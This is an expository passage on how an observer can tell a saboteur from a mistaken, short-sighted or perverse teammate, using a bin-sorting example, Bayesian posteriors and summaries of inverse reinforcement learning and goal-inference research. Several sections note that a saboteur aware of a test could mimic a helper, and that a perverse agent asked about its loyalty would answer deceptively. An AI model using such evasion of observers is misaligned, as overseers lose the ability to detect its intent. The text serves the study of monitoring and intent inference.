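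P(saboteur) / (P(saboteur) + P(helper with swapped bins)) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) = 16.8%

Only the priors appear in this formula, so a higher β or more valuable parts would bring the observer to the ceiling sooner but would not change it. The ceiling falls from 91% when 0.1% of helpers have swapped bins to 50% when 1% do and 9% when 10% do.

The 17% estimate is correct for a team with these proportions. Out of 1,000 teammates, 10 are saboteurs and about 50 are helpers that have the bins mixed up, so about one in six of those that keep filling the wrong bin is a saboteur. But an observer that accuses a teammate only when sabotage is more likely than not would now accuse none of them and miss all 10 saboteurs. To do better, it needs a different kind of evidence, such as how the teammate reacts when someone tells it which bin counts.

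### Inferring beliefs and goals together

When people have more varied choices than at the bins, different beliefs lead to different behaviour, and an observer can infer both beliefs and goals from the same actions. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give the example of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. A Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican truck might be in either spot. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building to check the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears. An observer that assumed he knew where the trucks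 were could explain the detour only as a slip.

Their model treats the student as an agent that sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then acts on them, with Boltzmann noise and a small cost for every step. For a single action, the observer computes

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percepts, old belief) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

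where percepts are what the agent sees. Because the action depends on beliefs and desires together, evidence about one is also evidence about the other. The detour suggests a liking for Mexican food only if the student thought the truck might be there.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 73 animated scenarios of this kind and asked how much the figure liked each truck and what it had first believed was in the far spot. The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the agent always knows the truth correlated at −0.02 for beliefs and only 0.72 for desires, so leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at matching people's judgments of what the agent wanted.

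A simple rule based only on the figure's direction of movement predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did (0.77), though it did worse on desires (0.62). The study also compared the model with people's judgments of an animated figure, which had no real beliefs to check against. The researchers left out five scenarios in which the figure's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent, so the test provides little evidence about erratic agents. They add that people may overestimate how well others plan in some situations, in which case human observers would have the wrong model too.

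Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn against treating systematic mistakes as noise. If a person smokes every day while wishing to quit, a model that allows only for random error may predict the smoking well but still infer that the person wants to smoke. Their model instead infers the person's preferences, beliefs, noise level and any bias towards immediate rewards together.

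One of their examples is an agent that takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, heading towards a noodle shop that is closed. Perhaps the agent wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or it went the long way to avoid the temptation of a donut shop on the direct route. In the model, inferences about the agent's beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If the agent was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route makes most sense if it likes noodles a lot. If it did not think the shop was open, its taste for noodles did not affect the route.

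Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk in their own words, and 31 others to explain one in which the agent passes a nearer donut shop and ends up at a farther one. People and the model agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk. False beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the donut shop twice and the café once. Of these, 54% thought it preferred the café, while the model put the probability at 59%. The human figure has a 7-point margin of error, so it is consistent with an even split, but an observer who only counted choices would have favoured the donut shop.

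### Learning how someone thinks the world works

A person's wrong model of what actions do is harder to infer than a false belief about a single object, because the model can be wrong in many more ways. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, therefore split the problem into two steps. The observer first learns a person's internal model of how actions work by watching them do tasks whose goals it knows. It then uses that model to infer what the person wants in tasks whose goals it does not know.

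Their starting point is a pair of equations from inverse reinforcement learning:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. The person picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). Earlier methods drew s′ from the real world, while Reddy and colleagues draw it from the person's internal model. On the known tasks, the observer has R but neither Q nor the internal model, so it searches jointly for values of both that make the person's actions probable, with a penalty wherever the first equation fails to hold. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks share one internal model.

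In the simulations closest to the swapped bins, the user moves around a grid of 49 cells with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move it down. The user acts almost perfectly on its own beliefs about the controls, but fails because those beliefs are wrong. A standard method that assumed the user knew the controls could not learn what the user wanted, but it learned accurate rewards once it had the user's internal model of the controls. A rival method learned the rewards and the internal model together, without known tasks. It did better than a random policy but much worse than the two-step method, which learns the internal model first. Reddy and colleagues link this gap to a theoretical result on how hard it is to deduce a person's rationality and preferences together.

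They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places, which gave nine known tasks. The observer drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and looked for the mixture that best explained how people played. The best fit was a slower game with weaker forces than the real one. This matches what the researchers saw, which was players crashing as if they had underestimated gravity.

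To test the inferred model, the researchers used it to help the players. For each key press, the program estimated where the player expected the lander to go, then fired the thruster that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched between thrusters far more often, making 84 actions a minute with help and 18 without.

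This is indirect evidence about what the players believed. The lander moved 30% more slowly with help, which might make the game easier whatever a player thinks about gravity. Reddy and colleagues say they cannot check the learned model against the players' real beliefs, which nobody knows. The method is also harder to apply to the bins because it needs tasks in which the teammate sincerely pursues a known goal. A saboteur could pretend to confuse the bins during those tasks and keep doing so afterwards.

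### Beliefs made up as excuses

An observer that can attribute any belief to a teammate can excuse any act. Reddy and colleagues ran into this problem in their own method. With only one known task, an internal model in which every action leads straight to the target explains whatever the person does. One remedy they give is to observe several tasks, because a belief that explains everything in one task will usually fail to explain another. The other is a prior that keeps the internal model close to reality, so that the person may mistake one real action for another but cannot imagine effects that no action has. In the scrambled grid, this prior could help when the controls were wrong in the same way everywhere, and had mixed effects when the errors varied from place to place.

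Under Bayes' rule, an excuse that could explain any behaviour gains little support from the behaviour observed. Suppose the 5% of helpers who are confused form a new belief about each part, equally likely to be right or wrong, instead of having the bins swapped. Any sequence of ten drops is then possible, but each has a probability of only 1 in 1,024. A saboteur produces ten wrong bins in a row 28% of the time. The posterior probability of sabotage is therefore 65% after four wrong bins and 98% after ten, so the 17% ceiling no longer applies.

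Confusing the bins is a better excuse because it predicts one particular pattern. Sabotage predicts that pattern equally well, so the verdict depends on how common this confusion is among loyal teammates. The observer should not choose that number to favor a teammate it likes. A figure of 5% means that about one loyal teammate in twenty confuses the bins, which someone could check by questioning teammates whose loyalty nobody doubts.

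A teammate's false belief also affects what it does in other situations. Suppose some parts fall on the floor, where nobody else will pick them up, and the teammate can either leave a fallen part or put it in the wrong bin. A helper that has the bins mixed up thinks it can earn a point for the team, so it picks up 88% of the fallen parts. A saboteur gains nothing either way and picks up half. If the teammate picks up four fallen parts in a row, the probability of sabotage drops from the 17% ceiling to 2%. A saboteur that knows about the test could pick up parts to look like a helper.

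### When the observer is the one who is wrong

When an observer watches several teammates, its own mistake looks different from one of theirs because its own affects how all of them appear. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 1% chance that it has the bins the wrong way round. If it is right about the bins, only the saboteurs and the helpers with swapped bins, about 6% of teammates, will keep filling the bin it thinks is wrong. If it is mistaken, 94% will. The probability that the observer is mistaken is 14% after one teammate does so and 72% after two out of two. After three out of three it is 98%, whereas an observer that never doubted its own map would judge all three to be likely saboteurs.

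This calculation assumes that teammates mix up the bins independently, but the Lunar Lander players' errors were not independent. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* reports that the internal model learned from earlier players' games was the same as the one learned from each player's own games. People often share a misconception, and if one supervisor misinformed three teammates, their agreement would be weak evidence about the collector.

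An observer that is sure of a teammate's goal can learn about the world from the teammate's actions. In a second experiment by Baker and colleagues, 176 people saw the path of a figure looking for its favourite food cart. They knew which food the figure preferred but not where the carts were, and had to infer the positions from its path. Their answers correlated at 0.91 with the full model and at 0.63 with the version in which the agent knows everything from the start. In the bin example, an observer that is sure of a teammate's loyalty can work out from the drops which bin the collector empties. If it is unsure of both the loyalty and the bin, it cannot determine both from the same drops.

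The observer may also see too little. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, point out that when an agent walks towards an apple, an observer can infer the agent's intention only by seeing both the agent and the apple. They built a simulated agent that estimates which goal an observer with a limited view would attribute to it. In one run, the agent wanted pears but first moved towards some apples, and it estimated that the observer would think it wanted apples. An agent that can anticipate a wrong inference could in principle act to prevent it, but the researchers tested only whether the agent's estimates matched people's judgments. The estimates did match in scenes where the agent's movements gave people evidence of its goal.

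In goal recognition, Pereira developed methods for observers that know their model of the world is imperfect. Some models are incomplete and list certain conditions or effects of an action as possible rather than known. Pereira adapted methods to these models that rely on landmarks, the steps that any plan for a goal must include, such as heating the soup when the goal is to make soup. He tested the adapted methods by removing information from complete models in an existing set of problems, and they did better than the originals at most levels of missing information. Other models are approximate, because a neural network learned from past observations how actions change the world. The methods for both kinds of model recognise goals in general, and Pereira did not test them on helpers and saboteurs. The approach for incomplete models also requires the observer to mark what it doesn't know,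 and an observer that is certain about the wrong bin would have marked nothing.

### Teammates who are still learning

Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's internal model stays the same while the observer watches. A new teammate is likely to learn on the job, so its early actions may reflect beliefs it has since dropped. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that sees only a learner's actions, while the learner also sees the reward each action brings. In that paper, regret is the reward the learner has lost by not taking the best action from the start.

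The first assumption is only that the learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out which action the learner prefers by guessing at each step that the learner's last action was the best one. The total reward the observer loses by following these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's own regret. The observer cannot find out how much the learner values the other actions. A learner that always takes the same action may value only that action or value all actions equally, and its behaviour would be the same in either case.

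At the bins, a helper and a saboteur prefer different actions, so this guarantee would be enough to tell them apart in the long run. But a teammate that doesn't care where the parts go could also use the right bin every time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a stronger result when the learner follows Boltzmann rationality and its reward estimates converge to the true rewards. The observer can then infer how much less the learner values worse actions from how often it chooses them. Knowing β, the observer computes the rewards that would produce the observed share of each action. If the learner's total error over T steps grows in proportion to √T, the observer's grows only slightly faster, roughly as √(T log T), so its average error per step goes to zero. Similar guarantees for some other measures of error are still conjectures. The researchers also note that the assumption is unrealistic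 for people, since a learner would need perfect estimates to become perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

Neither result covers a helper with swapped bins that never sees the collection, because it has no feedback to learn from. Suppose instead that after each part there is a 10% chance that the helper notices its mistake and uses the right bin from then on, apart from the usual slips. With the same priors as before, the probability of sabotage reaches 21% after four wrong bins in a row, 34% after ten, 60% after twenty and 97% after fifty. The probability is no longer capped at 17%, because a mistaken helper would probably have noticed by then.

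The order of the drops also matters if the observer assumes that helpers can learn. Four wrong bins followed by four right ones are what one would expect from a helper that discovered its mistake, and the reverse order is harder to explain that way. An observer that allows only for random errors treats both records as the same evidence, and either one leaves its probability of sabotage at 1%.

The observer has to be right about how easily the teammate could have noticed. If it assumes a 10% chance of noticing per part, but the teammate cannot see the collection at all, then after fifty parts it will be 97% sure that the loyal teammate is a saboteur.

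## Teammates who plan only a few steps ahead

A teammate can be loyal, know the facts and still harm the team because it didn't think far enough ahead. It picks the best action it can see, but the harm lies beyond its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. The error is therefore systematic rather than random, so the teammate would make the same choice again in the same situation.

### One shared part

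Suppose a single shared part lies next to the bins. The teammate can take it now and put it in the right bin, which earns the team 1 point, or leave it for an assembly that will earn the team 5 points at the next step. A teammate that plans fully leaves the part. A teammate that looks only one step ahead compares 1 point for taking the part with 0 for leaving it, and takes it.

The observer assumes β = 2 and full planning. It sees the team lose 5 − 1 = 4, so by the log-odds rule the act adds 2 × 4 = 8 to the log-odds of sabotage. The odds go from 1:99 to about 30:1, and the posterior rises from 1% to 97%. This one short-sighted choice raises suspicion as much as four wrong bins in a row, and the helper has to sort four ordinary parts correctly to bring the posterior back to 1%.

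A short horizon can also hide a saboteur. A saboteur that looks only one step ahead compares −1 for taking the part with 0 for leaving it, so it will probably leave the part. The team gets its assembly, and the probability the observer assigns to sabotage falls to about three in a million.

### Horizons and discount factors

The usual way to compute how good each state is starts from a value of zero everywhere and repeats one update:

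V_{i+1}(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V_i(s′))

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, r is the reward for that transition, and γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. Each pass lets the agent plan one step further ahead. A full planner repeats the update until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues model a short-sighted agent as one that stops after h passes. In the shared-part example, leaving the part is worth 0 after one pass and 5γ after two, so h = 2 is enough for a helper to make the right choice when γ is near 1.

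They also model short-sightedness by lowering γ. A helper with a low γ foresees the assembly but cares little about it, and takes the part if 5γ < 1, that is, if γ < 0.2.

In one of their simulations, a walker crosses an icy five-by-five grid with holes and two reward cells. Each move has a 20% chance of sliding sideways, falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10, and each reward is worth between 0 and 4. The walker heads for the reward at the bottom. A Boltzmann walker would do this only if that reward were not much smaller than the one at the top, so an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the top reward can't be much larger. But a walker that plans at most four steps ahead doesn't take the top reward into account, so the observer can't infer from its path how much it would value that reward.

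An observer that knows a walker has a short horizon can learn more from it than from a perfect planner. Suppose the walker plans five steps ahead and the larger reward is worth 4. A perfect planner goes round the hole to the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0, so an observer can't tell which from its path. The short-sighted walker goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where an observer watches a car merge into traffic and has to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. If the observer starts out considering all four equally likely, it can gain at most ln 4, or about 1.39, nats of information. It gained 0.004 nats from a driver that planned seven steps ahead, because all four reward functions led to much the same merge. It gained 0.70 nats from a driver that planned three steps ahead,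 because that driver went off the road to overtake the car in front when its reward function put enough weight on speed, and merged normally otherwise.

The same reasoning applies to the shared part. If the observer knows that every teammate looks only one step ahead, taking the part becomes evidence of loyalty, and the observer's estimate of the probability of sabotage drops from 1% to 0.1%.

Observers rarely know the horizon exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of behaviour models, even a slight error in γ removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one, as long as actions make a difference somewhere in the environment. This result concerns the worst case, however. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer that mistook a limited horizon for a low γ, or the reverse,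 still inferred rewards better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

Watching several agents with different planning horizons can help an observer infer both the horizons and the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care doctors who want the same outcome but differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. If the observer assigns the agents the wrong discount factors, either no reward function reproduces everyone's behaviour, so the observer can tell something is wrong, or exactly one does (up to a constant) and it may be the wrong one. In the paper's experiments with more than two agents, only a small set of discount factors fitted the behaviour, so the observer could often recover both the discount factors and the reward. But the method assumes that all the agents share one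 reward function, which an observer looking for a saboteur cannot assume.

### Planning on a budget

Many models of goal inference allow for agents with false beliefs but not for agents who plan only a few steps ahead. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, an agent may be wrong about the state of the world, but its action probabilities still depend on the estimated cost of the optimal plan from the state it believes it is in.

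Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model mistakes as part of the planning itself. Each time their simulated agent plans, it draws a random search budget, the number of states it can examine, which averages 38 in the main experiments. The search favors, with some randomness, states that look close to the goal by a rough estimate, such as the number of grid steps to it ignoring walls and locked doors. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last state it selected. It plans again only when it reaches the end of that path or something unexpected happens.

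An observer that wants to invert this process would have to sum over every plan the agent might have had in mind, which is not feasible. The method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), instead keeps a limited number of guesses called particles. Each particle consists of a goal and a partial plan for it. When the observer sees a new step, SIPS

- extends any particle whose plan has run out, by running the planner with a fresh budget;
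- multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if that guess were right;
- adds up the weights of the particles for each goal to get that goal's probability.

If a few particles end up with nearly all the weight, the method drops the low-weight particles and copies the high-weight ones. An optional step then proposes new goals near the agent's current position and new plans starting from about the point where a guess stopped matching the observations. This lets the observer reconsider a goal it had dropped.

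Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a Boltzmann observer in four simulated domains: a taxi fetching a passenger, an agent trying to reach one of three gems by collecting keys that each open one door, an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and an attacker breaking into computer servers. The Boltzmann observer has to estimate the value of states for every goal in advance. It could not finish this in the larger domains, so the researchers added a version that was given the states the agents would visit. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the record.

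| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Lettered blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 | 1,069 |

SIPS clearly beat the ordinary Boltzmann observer in the three larger domains, but much of the gap arose because the Boltzmann observer had not finished its computation. A Boltzmann version given advance knowledge, which no real observer would have, ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did. However, SIPS was more confident in the true goal earlier. Halfway through the block-stacking records, it gave the true word an average probability of 83%, against 29% for that version.

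The comparison also favours SIPS because the imperfect records came from the planning model SIPS assumes. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on plans made by five people instead, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the blocks, so it does not depend on agents planning exactly as it assumes.

### When the plan fails

A method that judges goals by how efficiently the agent approaches them has trouble once the agent makes its goal impossible to reach. In one run with the keys and gems, the agent wanted the blue gem, which lay behind two doors. It should have picked up two more keys first, but it used its only key on the first door.

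SIPS inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem when it turned towards the door near that gem, and kept this inference after the gem became unreachable. Its simulated planners make the same kind of error, since unlocking a door near the gem looks like progress to an agent with a small planning budget. The Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge ranked the red gem first both before and after the failure. A method based on Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison returned to giving all three gems equal probability, although it had earlier ruled out the red one. In a second failed run, this method identified the yellow gem, the only one still reachable, as the agent's goal.

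This is the dangerous case for a helper. An observer that infers what an agent wanted from what the agent can still achieve will take a wrecked plan as a sign that the agent wanted it wrecked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about machines that assist people, arguing that these machines must not take failure as evidence that a person never wanted the goal.

Alanqary and colleagues tested whether people allow for failed plans. They extended the SIPS model with the two other kinds of mistake in their classification, confused goals and badly executed plans, each with a small chance at every step. They then showed people animations of agents making such mistakes, pausing to ask which goals seemed most likely. After exclusions, 18 people judged 16 animations with gems, and 27 people judged a selection of 16 with lettered blocks.

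When an agent used up its key and locked itself out of the red gem, people recognised the red gem as its goal as soon as it opened the first door, although they knew it would never get there. The full model did the same, but the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem at that moment and raised that of the yellow gem, which needed no keys. When an agent trying to spell "pear" stacked "paer", people and the full model favoured "pear", while the Boltzmann model favoured "reap" because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

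The full model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than those of the Boltzmann model or any version with one kind of mistake removed. But when the agent in the gem puzzle took only a few false steps, the Boltzmann model and the version without planning mistakes did slightly better than the full model. The Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans with the blocks. Alanqary and colleagues think this is because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which is easily mistaken for a slip. Random noise may therefore adequately represent short planning when the damage is small and reversible, but not when the agent uses up something it needs.

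The researchers chose each model's settings to fit these same judgements, though the full model also did well with most other settings. A high correlation means that the model's judgements of agents are similar to people's, and people don't always know why they judge agents as they do. Participants noticed a mistake in 81% of the gem animations and 70% of the block animations that contained one, but they correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20% of the time.

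### Inferring how far a teammate plans

SIPS uses the same distribution of search budgets for every agent. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer the budget from behaviour, along with the reward. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action depends on its true value but not on how hard that value is to work out. The paper's example is an agent that walks to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to reach, but goes to the blue star when a maze makes the orange one hard to find. If the two walks to the orange star are equally long, a limited search explains both choices, but a fixed ranking of the stars with added noise does not.

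If k stands for the budget, the likelihood of an action is

P(a | s, R) = Σ_k P(k) × P(a | s, R, k)

where R is the reward function and P(k) describes how often this agent, or a group of similar agents, uses each budget. The observer looks for the R and P(k) that make the recorded actions most probable.

In the shared-part example, a teammate either plans one step ahead (k = 1) or plans fully. Suppose the observer assumes that equal shares of helpers and saboteurs look only one step ahead, and then sees a teammate take the part.

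| Share of teammates assumed to look one step ahead | Posterior probability of sabotage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

A full planner on the team's side would take the part about once in 3,000 times, so a short-sighted helper is the most likely explanation even when such helpers are uncommon. An observer can also use the short horizon to predict other choices, which was not possible with the swapped bins. An ordinary part earns its reward at once, so a short-sighted helper sorts it as well as a full planner does. With a 5% share of short-sighted helpers, seeing one ordinary part put in the right bin lowers the probability of sabotage from 18% to 3%, and seeing one put in the wrong bin raises it to 62%.

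Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20% and could not distinguish the five agents. Because the agents followed the method's assumptions, this shows only that the method can work under ideal conditions.

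With real people, the gains in prediction were small. In a game where a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener, the method and the Boltzmann model both identified the intended colour about 84% of the time when each fitted players by skill. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of players' moves, compared with 43.8% for the best earlier approach, which also models players as searching ahead. The inferred budgets were more informative. They rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as expected if they measure how much a player thinks.

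### The cost of allowing for limited planning

An observer can consider many horizons in a single calculation if the planner improves its answer step by step and can stop at any time. Jacob and colleagues run such a planner once to the greatest depth and read off the intermediate answers. In the shared-part example, the second pass of the value update starts from the result of the first, so calculating the longer horizon also gives the answer for the shorter one.

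Modeling several agents with separate horizons takes more computation. The simplest method tries every combination of discount factors, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Yao and colleagues instead use a search that picks promising combinations.

SIPS saves computation by planning only as far ahead as its simulated agents do. With the keys and gems, it needed about 3 seconds to start, while the ordinary Boltzmann observer needed 55 minutes and still failed to find usable values. The researchers ran the two methods on different computers and in different programming languages, so the times are not directly comparable, but SIPS also examined far fewer states, about 2,100 against 250,000. After its preparation, the Boltzmann observer takes less than a second for each new step, while SIPS has to keep planning, which took about 7 seconds a step for the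 server attacks. The method based on cost comparison was usually the most accurate but took up to 30 times as long per step as SIPS.

These times are for SIPS with 10 particles per goal and without the optional step. SIPS needs that step for badly flawed or failed plans, and the step can slow it down. To reproduce people's judgements, Alanqary and colleagues used about 100 particles per goal and averaged ten runs.

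Human observers also have limited capacity to reason about others' plans. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) asked 47 adults to guess what an agent was building from the parts it had collected so far. A model that considered every possible plan correlated with their answers at 0.77, while one that gave more weight to plans that are easy to predict reached 0.92. The gap is probably smaller in everyday cases, because the researchers picked puzzles on which the two models disagree. A few participants reasoned more like the first model, which fitted worst when the agent still had several parts to collect and many ways to do so.

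An observer can mistake a teammate's plan for sabotage when the teammate thinks further ahead than the observer does. Suppose a helper takes the shared part for a later use worth 10 that the observer has missed. The observer still sees a loss of 4 and puts the probability of sabotage at 97%, although the helper has gained the team 5.

### Tests with a hostile goal

None of these studies tested whether a model of limited planning can tell a helper from a saboteur. Every candidate reward in the icy grid was zero or positive. Yao and colleagues gave all their agents the same reward. Alanqary and colleagues used gems and words as goals, Nakahashi and Yamada used objects to build, and Jacob and colleagues' chess players all wanted to win.

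The server attacks come closest to testing for false attributions of hostile intent. All 20 candidate goals are hostile, such as stealing data from some servers or vandalising others, so the observer only has to work out which attack is under way and never considers that the user might be a careless administrator. SIPS's 87% accuracy there doesn't measure how often it would accuse an innocent user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that governments, militaries and the security industry will probably adopt mature versions of such methods to detect "suspicious intent".

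Ullman and colleagues included hindering among the possible goals, but the only mistakes their figures could make were random errors from Boltzmann noise. A test that combined hindering goals with short planning horizons would need both saboteurs and helpers who plan only a few steps ahead, because such a saboteur may leave the shared part alone and look like a loyal teammate.

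## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bad intent from bad judgement

A loyal teammate may have fixed habits, false beliefs or a short horizon, and each amounts to a different planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which planner a teammate has if it allows for every possible one.

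### The argument

They describe a person by a planner–reward pair (p, R), where p(R) is the policy that the planner p returns for the reward function R. A pair is compatible with an observed policy if p(R) equals that policy. To rule out missing data as the source of the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the complete policy, so it can already predict what the person would do in every situation. The argument has five steps:

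1. Behaviour reveals only the policy, which depends on the planner and the reward function together.
2. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.
3. Some pairs with the wrong reward function are about as simple as the simplest compatible pair, so preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude them.
4. The pair that people would consider a reasonable account of the person is probably more complex than these.
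5. To find the reasonable pair, the observer therefore needs an assumption about planners or rewards that it cannot get from behaviour.

Any reward function can fit an observed policy, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy is compatible with all of them. If a teammate with this planner keeps filling the wrong bin, it may want to help the team, want to harm it or not care. Assuming a particular planner narrows down the reward function, but at least one reward function will still fit as long as that planner can produce the policy.

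The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To work out how probable a policy is under a reward function, the observer has to average over planners:

P(policy | R) = Σ_p P(policy | R, p) × P(p)

An observer cannot tell bad intent from bad judgement in an agent's behaviour without P(p), its prior over planners. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 2 puts all of that prior's probability on one planner.

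If an assistant is trying to give a person what they want but knows nothing about their planner, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. In the bin example, an assistant that doesn't know which bin the person wants filled can do no better than toss a coin for each part, which loses half a point per part on average.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

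When several theories fit the data, people usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then give three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy and reveal nothing about what the person wants:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere;
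- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

Suppose a teammate can put parts in a red bin or a blue bin, and puts every part in the red one. Under these pairs, the teammate is following a blind routine, loves using the red bin, or hates using it and always does what it hates most.

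These pairs are simple because each can be computed from any compatible pair with two short instructions. One applies the planner to the reward function to get the policy, and the other wraps the policy in one of the three forms above. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair. If the two instructions add c bits in total, each degenerate pair has a program of at most K + c bits, so it is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair.

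A similar argument covers the pair (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of its reward function and then plans as p does. The two flips cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) and the behaviour is the same. Flipping both signs adds at most c bits to the pair's complexity, and since flipping them again restores the original, it also removes at most c bits.

The size of c depends on the programming language. In ordinary languages, flipping a sign or picking the largest number takes a line or so. But someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol and every other pair takes millions of symbols, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it. Even a small c can matter, because if each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. The proof therefore limits how strongly simplicity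 can favour the reasonable pair over a degenerate one, but doesn't show that they are equally probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of complexity that include a program's running time. They sketch a proof that a planner ignoring rewards remains among the simplest under these measures. The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if planners can read the reward function's code.

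The claim that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. One argument for it is that a reasonable pair has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, in an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even for one person at different times. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple way to derive people's values from their behaviour and have not found one.

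These points show that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest program that produces the same behaviour. If people do act by pursuing values with flawed planning, that simplest program may look much like the reasonable pair. This is the weakest step of the argument, but the problem of telling a loyal teammate from a hostile one doesn't depend on it, because flipping both signs barely changes the program's length, however complex the reasonable pair is.

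### Competent saboteurs and perverse helpers

A competent saboteur, who wants the team to fail and picks the action that best achieves this, behaves exactly like a perfectly perverse helper, who wants the team to succeed but always picks the action that is worst for it.

At the bins, the Boltzmann formula makes this easy to see, because

exp(β × (−Q)) = exp((−β) × Q)

Flipping the sign of the reward therefore has the same effect as flipping the sign of β. The less reward an action gives an agent with a negative β, the more strongly the agent prefers it. The table shows the share of parts that each kind of teammate puts in the right bin.

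| | Values the team's score | Values the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers better actions (β = 2) | 88% | 12% |
| Prefers worse actions (β = −2) | 12% | 88% |

When one choice affects later ones, as in a maze, a perverse helper matches a saboteur only if it plans its whole route to be as bad as possible by its own values. Flipping the sign of β isn't enough, because a saboteur's action values aren't the negatives of a helper's.

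A saboteur is harder to distinguish from a perverse helper than from a helper with a false belief about the bins. Like the saboteur, the perverse helper picks up only half of any fallen parts, because it values leaving a part the same as putting it in the wrong bin. Telling either one which bin counts changes nothing, because both already know. If the observer asks either one whose side it is on, it gives the answer that does the team the most harm.

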